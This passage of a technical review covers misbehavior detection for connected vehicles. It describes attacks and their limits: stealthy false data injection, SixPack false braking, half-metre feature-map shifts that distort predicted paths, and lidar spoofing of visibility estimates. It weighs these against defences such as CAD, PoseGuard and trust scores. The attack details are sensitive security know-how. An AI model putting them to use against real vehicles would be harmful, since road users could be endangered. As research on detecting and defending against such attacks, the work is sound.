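Even at the 3 m threshold, a false alarm rate of 0.3% with ten comparisons a second would cause about 100 false alarms an hour for every object the car tracks. The FuSeCar software can therefore require several inconsistent messages in a row before it raises a final alert. If the errors were independent, requiring three in a row at the 2 m threshold would reduce false alarms from one every two seconds to about one every 18 minutes. But a lasting GPS error would affect all three comparisons, and the rule also lets a brief false report through.

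### The detectable-error boundary in a US study

*Detecting and Rectifying Vehicle Malicious Misbehavior for Intersection Movement Assist*, a study funded by the Federal Highway Administration, used field measurements to estimate the boundary outside which an observing car flags another car's reported position. The researchers recorded at least 1,000 lidar and radar observations of a vehicle at each of several positions, in clear and dry weather. They combined the sensor errors with the GPS error that the US message standard allows for each vehicle and a heading error of 0.1 degrees. For each simulated position, they drew 100,000 random combinations of these errors to find the boundary at the 95% confidence level.

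The boundary is an ellipse around the reported car. It extended 3.5 m forwards and backwards at every distance tested, from 10 to 70 m ahead of the observer. Its sideways radius was 3.6 m when the car was 30 m away and grew with distance. This pattern is expected from the direction term in the formula, because an angular error shifts the apparent position of a car directly ahead to the side but hardly changes its distance. A standard US highway lane is about 3.7 m wide, so a car 30 m away could report a position almost a full lane from its true one without crossing the boundary. Rain or a worse heading sensor would probably widen the boundary.

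The researchers then simulated Intersection Movement Assist, a system that warns drivers waiting at a stop sign when an approaching car on the main road leaves too little time to cross. The approaching car could misreport its position, and an observing car compared the report with its own sensor readings. If the report fell outside the boundary, the observing car broadcast a correction, and the waiting car recalculated whether it had time to cross.

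The researchers set the approaching car's true position at 1.5 or 3 m inside or outside the zone where crossing is unsafe. For each of these four positions, they simulated an honest report and three false ones, running each case 100,000 times. When there was no hazard, the corrections reduced false hazard detections by 83% to 90%. When there was a hazard, the system's performance improved by 80% to 99%, and the gains were largest for the largest false shifts.

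These percentages compare the waiting car's decisions with and without corrections. They don't measure the share of false reports detected or the number of crashes avoided. In the worst case without a hazard, the uncorrected system gave a false warning 93% of the time, so a 90% reduction would leave false warnings in about 9% of runs. With no attack and the approaching car well outside the unsafe zone, the benefit was only about 0.5%.

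False shifts of 1.5 m usually stayed inside the boundary, so the observer sent no correction. Many were harmless, and some even helped. When a car 1.5 m outside the unsafe zone reported that it was 3 m outside, the waiting driver received fewer false warnings than without the false shift, because GPS noise was less likely to move the reported position into the zone. But a shift of only 3 m, still less than the 3.5 m boundary, could reverse the correct decision for the same car. The effect of a small error therefore depends on how close the true situation is to the point where the decision changes.

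The simulation also gave the observer a view of the approaching car and did not include a dishonest observer. A false correction could create the hazard the system is meant to prevent.

### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

Some errors pass at any threshold because they fit the model that the check relies on. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for the software that power companies use to estimate the condition of the grid from meter readings. In the linear version of the problem,

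$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ contains $m$ meter readings, $x$ contains $n$ unknown quantities (here voltage angles), and $e$ is the meter noise. The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. The software finds the values of $x$ that best fit the readings:

$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz$$

The matrix $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. The software raises an alarm if the length of the residual vector, $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Engineers can calculate $\tau$ from the false alarm rate they will accept.

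Now suppose an attacker chooses any vector $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The attack leaves the residual unchanged but makes the estimate wrong by $c$. It works because the false readings match what untampered meters would have produced if the true state had been $x + c$. The attacker can make $c$ as large as they like, and lowering the threshold does not help.

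The attacker must know $H$, which changes with maintenance and outages, and control suitable meters. Liu and colleagues prove that such an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than $m - n$ meters, but far fewer can be enough. In a test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed only ten to put a chosen error into a chosen quantity, because each unknown directly affects only the meters near it.

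The same mathematics applies to a pedestrian seen by both a car and a roadside unit. Let $x$ be the pedestrian's position along one coordinate, $z_1$ the onboard reading and $z_2$ the roadside reading. Both measure the same quantity, so

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} x + \begin{pmatrix} e_1 \\ e_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

An error leaves the residual unchanged only if it shifts both readings by the same amount, and so has the form $(c, c)$. An attacker who controls only the roadside unit produces an error $(0, a)$, which changes the residual whenever $a$ is not zero. If both sources have equal weight, the estimate moves by $a/2$, the onboard residual changes by $-a/2$, and the roadside residual changes by $+a/2$.

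That trace may still be too small to trigger an alarm. Without noise, the residual vector has length $|a|/\sqrt{2}$, so the attack passes if $|a| \le \sqrt{2}\,\tau$. If the check tolerates a difference of 2 m between the two readings, the attacker can shift the roadside report by 2 m and the combined estimate by 1 m. Liu and colleagues call this use of the tolerance a generalized attack and prove that the resulting error has an upper limit when no perfectly hidden attack is possible.

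The limit disappears if a parked van hides the pedestrian from the car. Then $z_2$ is the only reading, the best estimate is $\hat{x} = z_2$, and the residual is zero for any value the roadside unit sends. Even excellent radar and lidar on the car can't expose a false report about a pedestrian they can't detect. A second camera on the same roadside unit wouldn't help either if the attacker controls everything the unit broadcasts.

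### Plausible driving that never happened

A check that uses only one car's messages has a similar weakness, since a false sequence of messages passes if a real car could have moved that way. *SixPack* (Pollicino, Stabili and colleagues, 2021) exploited this with the first version of the attack in which a car pretends to brake and then gradually corrects its reported position.

Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues report that F2MD, the message-based detection framework, detected about 80% of the false messages from the original SixPack attack but only about 40% of those from SixPack v2, which constructs a more realistic path back. Most of its alarms were wrong, with 32% correct for the first version and 19% for the second.

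Onboard sensors can reveal the false braking because the reported and true positions separate quickly. If a car reports braking at 8 m/s² but continues at a steady speed, the gap exceeds the FuSeCar check's 2 m tolerance after about 0.7 seconds. At the end of the attack, the gap falls back within the tolerance, so the check can no longer use it to detect the false position.

The sensor check also missed attackers hidden behind other vehicles. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of correct alarms with the share of attacks found, was 0.91, when every non-attacking vehicle took part. Nearly all its alarms were correct, so it found about 84% of the attacks. F2MD found slightly more in the same comparison because any vehicle within radio range can check a message without seeing its sender, but it also raised many false alarms.

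The FuSeCar team later tested its detector against SixPack v2 on real hardware, with lidar and V2X radios. The detector identified the false messages, but the team gives no detection or false alarm rates for these tests.

### Half-metre shifts that change a predicted path

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that targets objects the car can see. The paper studies collaborative perception, in which vehicles and roadside units pool sensor data to detect objects. In the type attacked, each participant shares a feature map, a grid of numbers that a neural network computes from its lidar data, and the receiving car merges the maps before it detects objects. The attacker is a legitimate participant that alters only its own map, so its signature remains valid.

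Earlier attacks added fake objects or hid real ones, but this one makes a real vehicle appear up to half a metre from its true position. A single shift of this size rarely matters, so the attacker plans a series of them over several frames. The receiving car's tracking software treats the shifts as movement, and its prediction software extends that movement into the future. In the tests, a shift of 0.5 m per frame caused a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which grew to an average error of 3 to 5 m in the predicted path.

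The attacker can use this to make a car in the next lane seem to be moving into the victim's lane, so the victim brakes for no reason. The attacker can also make a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane seem to be out of the way, so the victim brakes too late.

| Test | Result with simulated data | Result with data from real vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a detected object to a chosen position in one frame (shifts of 0.5 to 2 m) | 75% to 94% | 76% |
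| Making another vehicle's predicted path come within 3 m of the victim (at most 0.5 m per frame) | 19% to 50% | 7% to 11% |
| Causing unnecessary braking in a driving simulator | 9 of 12 runs | not tested |
| Delaying necessary braking in a driving simulator | 4 of 10 runs | not tested |

The single-frame attack counted as successful if the area shared by the detected outline and the attacker's chosen outline was more than half of the total area the two covered. The ranges cover different perception models and, in the second row, different amounts of knowledge about the victim's prediction software. In the driving simulator, where the victim could react, unnecessary braking cut the car's speed by an average of about half within a second. When the attack delayed braking, the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and some runs ended in collisions at 12 to 14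 km/h.

The attack was much less effective at changing predicted paths in the data from real vehicles. Each version succeeded in 7% to 11% of only 45 scenarios, or three to five times. Some attempts failed for reasons unrelated to security software. For example, the tracker's Kalman filter smoothed away very small shifts, and a car that kept a comfortable distance did not need to brake.

Existing defences detected 4% to 13% of the multi-frame attacks when set to flag 5% of cases without an attack. Random flagging at the same rate would catch 5% of attacks. Checks that compare occupied areas found little difference because the shifted outline still overlapped most of the original. Other defences compare whole feature maps, but the attack changes far less than 1% of each map, so it barely affects the overall comparison.

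Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called PoseGuard, which concentrates on individual objects:

1. It selects objects whose predicted paths could affect the car's own driving.
2. It compares the position from the pooled data with the position from the car's own sensors, and continues only if they disagree.
3. It compares the participants' feature maps in the small area around that object and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

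At the same 5% false alarm rate, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the multi-frame attacks in simulated data and 49% to 53% in data from real vehicles. It also detected the attack in all 22 driving-simulator runs. PoseGuard mainly detects the unusually strong contribution that an attacker has to make to outweigh the honest participants' data.

An attacker can skip strengthening the data and accept a lower success rate. The researchers argue that such an attack cannot move objects reliably, but in their single-frame tests it still succeeded in 42% to 68% of cases, while PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15%. Those tests used only PoseGuard's third step, so they leave out any attacks that would have passed the second step because a small shift looked like ordinary sensor error.

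A simpler defence would be for the car to ignore other participants' data about any object its own sensors see well enough. The car would then lose little by rejecting a report that shifts a vehicle in plain view by half a metre. But it would have to know reliably which areas its sensors cover, and Zhang and colleagues consider it an open problem to do this without losing the shared data about hidden objects.

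## Reports about places the vehicle cannot see

A roadside report is most useful when something blocks the car's view, which is also when the car's own sensors cannot check it. If a parked van hides the crossing at Helmond, any pedestrian position the roadside unit sends produces a residual of zero, as the earlier calculation showed. The car can still check the report against another observer's view, or against rules that hold whether or not it can see the place.

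### Empty space and hidden space

A car's detection software produces a list of objects. If the list contains no pedestrian on the crossing, the sensors may have seen empty road there, or they may not have seen the crossing. A useful check has to distinguish these cases, so it needs to label each place as free, occupied or unknown.

| What the car's sensors show | Roadside unit reports a pedestrian | Roadside unit reports free space |
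|---|---|---|
| Free: bare road | Conflict | Agreement |
| Occupied: a pedestrian | Agreement | Conflict |
| Unknown: no view | No check possible | No check possible |

A check that treats unknown space as free will raise false alarms. A van that blocks 10 degrees of the car's view hides a strip about 5 m wide at a distance of 30 m. The check would flag every honest report of a pedestrian in that strip as false, and the car would discard warnings it needs because its own sensors cannot detect the pedestrian.

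False reports of free space are just as hard to refute. Ansari and colleagues point out that a receiver can check such a claim only once it has a direct line of sight to the area. By then a car may be too close to stop.

In *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (2021), Tsukada, Arii and colleagues simulated a check that has this problem. A car accepts an awareness message from an unfamiliar vehicle if that vehicle is near the edge of radio range, where new vehicles normally appear, or if the car's own sensors detect it. The car rejects all other newcomers, including an honest car that has just emerged from behind a building.

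In simulated Luxembourg traffic, cars with forward sensors rejected 24.0% of valid messages. All-round sensors with the same 80 m range reduced this only to 22.8%. When the cars also used objects that other vehicles had reported in CPMs, the rate fell to 18.2% with forward sensors and 16.1% with all-round ones. Other vehicles' reports therefore reduced false rejections more than all-round sensors did. The cars still rejected 87% to 88% of the attack messages, but the simulated attackers falsified only their own positions. An attacker who invents an object in a CPM might make a later false awareness message from the same place look credible.

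### How a car works out what it can see

*Sensor Visibility Estimation* (2022) frames the problem as whether a sensor could detect an unknown object if one were at a given location. The answer depends on the sensor's range and angle, anything between it and the object, and the object's height and material. A low wall can hide a child but not a lorry, so the sensor may be able to detect one kind of road user at a location but not another.

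Many earlier detectors assumed that a sensor's view is a fixed circle or cone. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) argue in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* that this assumption fails in cities, where vehicles and buildings constantly change the visible area. Their software estimates that area by tracing rays through each lidar image. The software can then predict which objects a vehicle or roadside sensor should have reported, and does not penalise that vehicle or sensor for missing the others.

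An attacker can also corrupt the car's estimate of what it can see. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of ray tracing that treats the farthest lidar return at each angle as the limit of the view. If an attacker uses a laser to create a false return behind the parked van, the software marks that area as visible. An accurate roadside report of a pedestrian there would then seem to conflict with the car's own sensors. The team needed at most 150 false points to distort the estimate badly, and earlier attacks had already produced more than that.

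Their alternative is a neural network, trained on both normal and attacked lidar data, that estimates the probability that each patch of ground is visible. The software runs the network several times with different parts switched off at random. If the outputs vary widely, it treats the estimate as uncertain. Training made the network more resistant to known attacks, and unfamiliar attacks produced noticeably higher uncertainty.

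### Collaborative Anomaly Detection

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) present Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), in which vehicles check detections against one another's views. They designed it for collaborative perception, where one dishonest participant can make a nonexistent vehicle appear in a victim's detections or make a real one disappear. They describe CAD for vehicles but say that roadside computers could replace some of the vehicles.

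Each participant turns its lidar points into a map of the road around it:

1. It discards points that are not on the road, fits a plane to the ground and separates the ground points from the rest.
2. It groups the remaining points into clusters and draws an outline around each one. The area inside is **occupied**.
3. It divides its surroundings into 360 sectors of one degree each and looks for stretches where the laser hit only ground. These are **free**.
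4. Everything else is **unknown**, including everything more than about 50 m away, where the points are too sparse.

The third step requires positive evidence that the ground is empty. No laser reaches the area behind a parked van, so that area stays unknown.

The vehicles then exchange maps, which are only about 10 kilobytes each. Their lidars complete a scan every 0.1 seconds, but not at the same moment, so the receiving vehicle must align the maps in time. Each sender tracks its clusters from one scan to the next and attaches an estimate of how each cluster is moving and turning. The receiver uses these estimates to move every occupied region to where it should be at the time of the receiver's latest scan. It then removes the newly covered ground from the sender's free region.

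Without alignment, the front of a moving car would extend into space that another vehicle had marked as free. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by delaying about half of the scans by 0.1 seconds. At a false positive rate below 5%, alignment raised the detection rate from 35% to 60% for invented vehicles and from 15% to 40% for removed ones.

Two checks follow. Let $S_O^{(i)}$ and $S_F^{(i)}$ be the occupied and free regions on vehicle $i$'s map, with the receiving car as vehicle 0. The first check looks for places that one vehicle calls occupied and another calls free:

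$$\varepsilon_{\text{occ}} = \bigcup_{i,j}\left(S_O^{(i)} \cap S_F^{(j)}\right)$$

The receiving car then merges the maps. It keeps its own regions and adds those of the others, except where the maps conflict:

$$S'_F = S_F^{(0)} \cup \left(\bigcup_{i \ge 1} S_F^{(i)} - \varepsilon_{\text{occ}} - S_O^{(0)}\right)$$

The merged occupied region $S'_O$ has the same formula with $O$ and $F$ exchanged. The second check compares the merged map with $Y$, the outlines of all the objects that the pooled data led the car to detect:

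$$\varepsilon_{\text{spoof}} = \bigcup_{y \in Y}\left(y \cap S'_F\right) \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{remove}} = \bigcup_{s \in S'_O}\left(s - Y\right)$$

No detected object should stand on free ground, and every occupied patch should lie inside a detected object. CAD ignores conflicts smaller than a threshold area.

### One ghost vehicle and one hidden vehicle

Suppose a lorry hides part of a junction from the receiving car. An honest car on the side street can see that part, and an attacker is also nearby. The threshold is 1 m², a figure used only for illustration.

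The attacker first makes a ghost vehicle, 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, appear in the hidden part. The receiving car's map marks that area as unknown, and the honest car's map marks it as free. If the attacker leaves the area unknown on its own map, no two maps conflict and $\varepsilon_{\text{occ}}$ is empty. The merged map marks the area as free because the honest car's map does. The ghost lies entirely within this free area, so $\varepsilon_{\text{spoof}}$ is 9 m² and the receiving car raises an alarm.

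If the attacker instead marks the ghost's location as occupied, the first check finds a 9 m² conflict with the honest car's map. The merging rule then removes the disputed ground from $S'_F$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spoof}}$ falls to zero. The receiving car has detected a conflict between two vehicles' maps, but it no longer has accepted evidence against the ghost.

Suppose a real vehicle is crossing the hidden part and the attacker removes it from the detections. The honest car's lidar outlines an occupied patch of 4 m by 1.8 m. No detected object covers the patch, so $\varepsilon_{\text{remove}}$ is 7.2 m² and the alarm sounds. If the attacker marks the patch as free, the first check reports the 7.2 m² as a conflict and the second check finds nothing.

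Without the honest car, every one of these quantities is zero, whether the attacker invents a vehicle or hides one.

An attacker could also contradict honest maps to turn as much of the merged map as possible into unknown space. The attacker cannot erase what the receiving car detects, because CAD trusts the car's own map, and contradicting that map would expose the attacker. But this trust assumes that the car's lidar is reliable, and Zhang and colleagues did not study attacks on it.

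### Why the reported detection rates differ

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%, but their main results table contains much lower figures. They ran each attack in 300 simulated scenarios with three to five connected vehicles, always placing the target within 30 m of the victim.

| Shared data and attack | Alarm at the attacked spot | All anomalies detected | False positive rate |
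|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar points, invented vehicle | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| Lidar points, removed vehicle | 81.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% |
| Feature maps, invented vehicle | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| Feature maps, removed vehicle | 83.6% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| Object lists, invented vehicle | 80.8% | 84.8% | 2.7% |

The figures of 38% and 42.5% cover the whole scene, including ordinary mistakes by the perception software, such as failing to notice a distant car. CAD could not detect many of these misses because the cars were outside the range of the maps. The figures therefore do not mean that CAD missed most of the removed vehicles. When the team counted only alarms at the attacked spot, CAD did about equally well against invented and removed vehicles.

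The remaining gap, between about 83% and 91.5%, probably comes from attacks that failed. The alarm rate at the attacked spot is a share of all scenarios, including those in which the attack did not change what the victim detected. Across the four attacks on lidar points and feature maps, 90.7% succeeded on average, and the alarm sounded in 83.0% of scenarios. Dividing the second figure by the first gives almost exactly the 91.5% in the abstract. The paper does not show this calculation, so this is only a likely explanation. In the software appendix to the conference version of *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) leave out the 91.5% and promise only to reproduce the table.

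The table omits the attack that removes a vehicle from shared object lists, the kind of data in a CPM, because it succeeded in only 0.3% of scenarios. If an attacker leaves an object out of one list, the object still appears in the list of an honest vehicle that can see it.

CAD was less reliable for pedestrians, which matters for a case like Helmond's. It measures conflicts in square metres, and a pedestrian seen from above covers a small fraction of one, so small mapping errors can look like an attack. For invented pedestrians, the detection rate was 78.4%, but the false positive rate rose to 14.5%. For invented cyclists, the rates were 81.7% and 6.5%.

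The team also recorded eight scenarios with three real cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and applied the attacks and CAD to the recordings. CAD detected 85.3% of anomalies with a false positive rate of 2.6%, and its alarms came an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. In one scenario, a car turning right could not see the spot where the attacker had placed a ghost, but another honest car could, and its map exposed the ghost. In another, a car was pulling out of a parking place and its own lidar data showed the removed vehicle, so it got a warning 2.1 seconds before the potential collision without needing a second honest car.

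### The need for an honest witness

Zhang and colleagues say that CAD can work only if at least one honest vehicle observes the attacked region. Their scenarios usually met this condition, as the honest vehicles' maps together covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim and 99.9% of the area within 10 m. When CAD used everyone's maps, it detected 80% to 85% of all anomalies in the tests with invented vehicles and about 40% in the tests with removed vehicles. When it used only the victim's own map, those rates fell to 70% to 78% and 24% to 29%, respectively.

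Most roads have far fewer connected vehicles than these simulations. Where roadside units far outnumber onboard units, as in the US deployment described earlier, a car would often pass a roadside unit with no other equipped vehicle nearby. The roadside unit would then be the only source of information about the hidden crossing, and CAD would have nothing to compare its messages with.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* tests its method on simulated groups of three to five vehicles that share object lists. The method flagged 90% of attackers that hid one object and all of those that invented one, while wrongly flagging 3% to 6% of honest participants. But if only one honest vehicle can see the object, the method has only that vehicle's report to compare with the attacker's, and it may be unable to identify the false one.

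The same paper does not consider attackers that falsely claim an object is outside their view. The method would ignore the missing report in that case, so a hacked roadside unit could hide a pedestrian by claiming that it cannot see the crossing. A car that treats the crossing as unknown loses a warning but can still approach with care, while a car that takes the missing report to mean the crossing is empty may drive straight on.

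Efforts to save radio capacity can also remove the repeated reports that a consistency check needs. Ansari and colleagues note that European rules let senders cut repeated reports of the same object when the channel is busy.

### Ghosts and hijacked vehicles at Helmond

The SECREDAS project at Helmond defined three anomalies that a receiver can find by comparing CPMs with its own sensors.

| Anomaly | What the messages claim | What the receiver's sensors show |
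|---|---|---|
| Usurped position | Two senders with different identities place a vehicle at the same position | An object at that position |
| Ghost | There is a vehicle at a position | No vehicle there |
| Hijacked vehicle | There is no vehicle at a position | A vehicle there |

The second and third correspond to CAD's two rules, which flag a detected object on free ground and an occupied patch without a detected object. For a ghost, "no vehicle there" must mean that the sensors saw empty road. If it also includes places the sensors cannot see, the check will flag honest reports from around corners.

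A usurped position is different because two senders claim the same position, and the sensors detect something there, which fits both claims. Radar cannot match the detected object to a certificate, so it cannot establish which identity belongs to it. The receiver can still conclude that at least one claim is false, because two vehicles cannot occupy the same space.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues give no detection rates for these anomalies.

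### Checking a traffic light

The traffic light detector at Helmond checks the SPaT and MAP messages for conflicting green signals. It needs no view of the lights, so it works in fog or around a corner, and it covers all the approaches at once.

However, it finds only contradictions. If an attacker swaps the phases, so that the broadcast shows green for north–south traffic while the actual lights show red, the messages still describe a normal intersection and contain no contradiction.

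A camera could catch that if it has a clear view of the signal and the car can identify which signal applies to its lane. The car must also compare the colour with a message about the same moment, because the light may change while an old message is waiting to be processed. But the camera cannot verify the remaining green time in advance. Suppose a car is 80 m from the stop line, travelling at 50 km/h, and the broadcast gives six more seconds of green. The car needs 5.8 seconds to reach the line, so it can check the timing only when it is almost there.

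| Attack | Conflict rule | Car's camera |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast shows green everywhere, lights are correct | Detects it | Detects it if the car's own light is red |
| Broadcast swaps red and green, lights are correct | Misses it | Detects it once the light is in view |
| Broadcast gives a false time until the next change | Misses it | Detects it only when the light changes at the wrong time |
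| Attacker turns the actual lights green everywhere | Detects it if the broadcast matches the lights | Misses it if only the car's own light is in view |

The last row matters because the hacker in the Helmond scenario may control the lights themselves or only the broadcast. If the hacker controls the lights, the camera and the message agree but both are dangerous to follow, so the two checks are useful together. When heavy rain hides the lights, as in the Texas demonstration, only the conflict rule can be used.

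### When the traffic signal checks the vehicles

Roadside equipment has the same difficulty when it checks messages from vehicles. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, studies I-SIG, an American system that sets green times from the positions and speeds that approaching cars report. A car that falsely reports that it is waiting far back in a lane can make the system infer a long queue and give that lane green time it doesn't need, causing congestion elsewhere.

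A traffic camera could expose the false position only if it fell within the camera's range, which the team set at 91 m, a common specification. Radio messages typically arrive from more than 300 m away, and attackers usually claimed positions about 300 m from the centre of the intersection, well outside the camera's view.

The detector fills the gap with a model of how drivers follow one another. In Newell's car-following model, a car keeps a distance of

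$$s = v\tau + d$$

behind the car in front, where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ is a reaction time of about 1.0 to 1.7 seconds and $d$ is a stopping distance of about 6 to 9.6 m. Suppose the last car that the camera can see has stopped 80 m from the intersection. With $d = 8$ m, the next car in the lane should stop at about 88 m. If it reports a position of 106 m, its suspicion score is 18 m. The estimated position then serves as the reference for the car behind it, and so on out to the limit of radio range.

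Cars without radios complicate this, because an unseen one may explain a gap. The detector waits for such cars to enter the camera's view and works out where they must have been earlier.

Drivers also change lanes, which the model does not cover, so a high score alone is weak evidence. The detector therefore recalculates the signal plan without each of the five most suspicious cars in turn. If leaving out a car reduces the total predicted delay by more than a set percentage, the detector flags that car as an attacker.

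The team tested this on simulated traffic at a model of a real intersection. Each rate refers to a traffic snapshot that the controller uses to plan its next phase.

| Share of cars with radios | Attacks detected at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 78.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 69.6% | 85.6% | 95.4% |

The first row covers a different attack, in which a car reports a falsely low speed, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. In the other rows, the detector missed about a quarter of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A 5% false positive rate would mean roughly three to six false alarms an hour at one intersection. Camera noise made little difference, even at three times the normal level, because attackers usually had to misreport their position by more than 18 m to cause much delay.

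These results depend on having time to wait. For live use, the team allowed six seconds for hidden cars to come into view and about 15 more for the calculation on a Raspberry Pi. With half the cars connected, the shorter wait raised the false positive rate by five percentage points at the same detection rate of 98.1%. Such delays are acceptable at a traffic signal because the congestion attacks take about 18 minutes to build up. A car approaching a hidden crossing has only a few seconds, and no comparable rule predicts whether someone is standing behind a parked van.

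## Deciding which source is wrong

If the roadside unit at Helmond reports a pedestrian on the crossing and the car's camera shows no one there, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which. Identifying the wrong source takes more sources than detecting an error, and control theorists have worked out how many are needed.

### How many false sources a car can identify

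Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a system with $p$ sensors, of which an attacker controls up to $q$. The attacker can make those sensors report any value, and the receiver does not know which sensors they are. Without noise, the model is

$$x^{(t+1)} = Ax^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = Cx^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

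Here $x$ is the state, such as a pedestrian's position and speed, and $A$ carries it forward one time step. The matrix $C$ converts the state into sensor readings $y$, and $e$ contains the attacker's errors, which are zero for honest sensors. The receiver can always recover the true state from $T$ time steps if and only if, for every $z \neq 0$,

$$\left|\,\text{supp}(Cz) \cup \text{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \text{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\right| > 2q$$

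where "supp" is the set of sensors whose entries are not zero. Since $z$ stands for the difference between two possible states, the condition says that any two states must produce different readings in more than $2q$ sensors. In other words, the remaining sensors must still determine the state after the removal of any $2q$ of them.

To see why, suppose two states differ in the readings of only $2q$ sensors. An attacker who controls half of those sensors can make them report what they would show in the wrong state. Then $q$ sensors support one state, $q$ support the other, and the rest fit both, so no calculation can determine which half the attacker controls.

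Detecting errors is easier than correcting them. Lee, Shim and Eun prove in *On Redundant Observability* (2018) that a receiver can detect errors in up to $q$ sensors if the state can still be determined after removing any $q$ of them. The same sensors can therefore detect twice as many errors as they can correct. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020), which allows for nonlinear motion, also requires fewer than half of the sensors to be compromised.

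When a pedestrian is in full view, the radar, lidar, camera and roadside unit each measure the pedestrian's position, so any one of them could determine it alone. The bounds then give the following numbers.

| Sources that observe the pedestrian | False sources the car can detect | False sources it can reliably identify |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, lidar, camera and roadside unit | up to 3 | 1 |
| Lidar, camera and roadside unit | up to 2 | 1 |
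| Camera and roadside unit | 1 | 0 |
| Roadside unit only | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the three onboard sensors place the pedestrian 12 m ahead and the roadside unit reports 15 m. According to Fawzi and colleagues, the best possible method is to find the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. Here, that set is the roadside unit alone. If the camera also reports 15 m, two sources support each distance and the method cannot tell which pair is false. If the lidar then reports 15 m too, the method identifies the radar as false, although it is the only correct source left.

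If the car has only the camera and the roadside unit, removing $2q = 2$ sources leaves none, so the car cannot identify even one false source. This helps explain why the Helmond detector flagged far more healthy measurements after it lost its radar and lidar.

The bound counts sources that can fail separately, and a car may have fewer of those than it has sensors. A bad GPS fix makes the radar, lidar and camera all disagree with the roadside unit by the same amount, so a majority vote identifies an accurate roadside unit as faulty. The number of separate sources also depends on the quantity measured. In the Helmond detector, only the roadside unit reports a heading directly. The car can calculate a walking pedestrian's heading from successive positions measured by other sensors, but this does not work for someone standing at the kerb, so the car cannot even detect a false heading in that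 case.

Real sensors also have noise. Lee and colleagues show that if none of the $p$ sensors has noise above $v_{\max}$, a residual larger than $\sqrt{p}\,v_{\max}$ means at least one reading is false. For four sensors with noise of at most 0.3 m, this threshold is 0.6 m. An attack may still go undetected below the threshold, but the error it causes in the estimate is limited.

### Majorities, the car's own sensors and trust scores

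A majority rule blames whichever source disagrees with most of the others. It works while honest sources outnumber false ones, but a car at a quiet junction can't know whether they do. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GLST* that several malicious vehicles can form a false consensus and raise one another's scores. Their attackers did this without coordinating, because each altered its data in a similar way. Their proposed defence compares each sender's data at several scales and also checks it against the car's own view of the scene. With four attackers, it kept average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, at 69%, while defences based on a single comparison deteriorated severely.

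Many systems avoid the vote by trusting the car's own sensors. Collaborative Anomaly Detection does this when it merges maps. This rule settles a conflict between two sources, which the mathematics otherwise leaves open, but only by assuming that the car's sensors are right. If someone has fooled the car's lidar, the car will reject true warnings. The rule also doesn't help with messages about a crossing that the car can't see.

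A trust score can help when only the sender can see the place it reports on. The car bases the score on how well the sender's reports match other evidence in areas that other sources can also see. This is reasonable for faults, since a badly calibrated camera will probably be wrong in those areas too. It is much weaker against an attacker, who can report the visible traffic accurately for an hour and then invent a pedestrian behind a van.

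### Trust scores at a simulated T-junction

In the Ohio State University simulations by Redmill and Srinivasan, each vehicle sends a list of objects and an outline of the road it sees as free. Before combining any data, the receiving car compares the senders with one another, then with its own view. Its own score stays fixed at 1.0, and every other vehicle starts at 0.7. After each check, a sender's score $t$ becomes

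$$t_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \alpha t + (1-\alpha)\,d\,t & \text{if its report conflicts with other evidence} \\ \alpha t + (1-\alpha)\min(t/d,\ 0.9) & \text{if it is consistent} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is a penalty factor below 1 and $\alpha$ controls how much weight the old score keeps. The car permanently ignores any sender whose score falls below 0.5.

In the T-junction scenario, the attacker placed its false vehicle where the receiving car could not see. The car first flagged the attacker after about 6.3 seconds, when an honest vehicle's view began to overlap the false report, and excluded the attacker at about 7 seconds. The false vehicle could still enter the combined data during the 0.7 seconds in between. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 m in that time.

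Past good behaviour lengthens this delay. If each conflict lowered the score by 5% (an illustrative figure), a new sender would fall below 0.5 after seven conflicts, while one that had built its score up to 0.9 would take 12.

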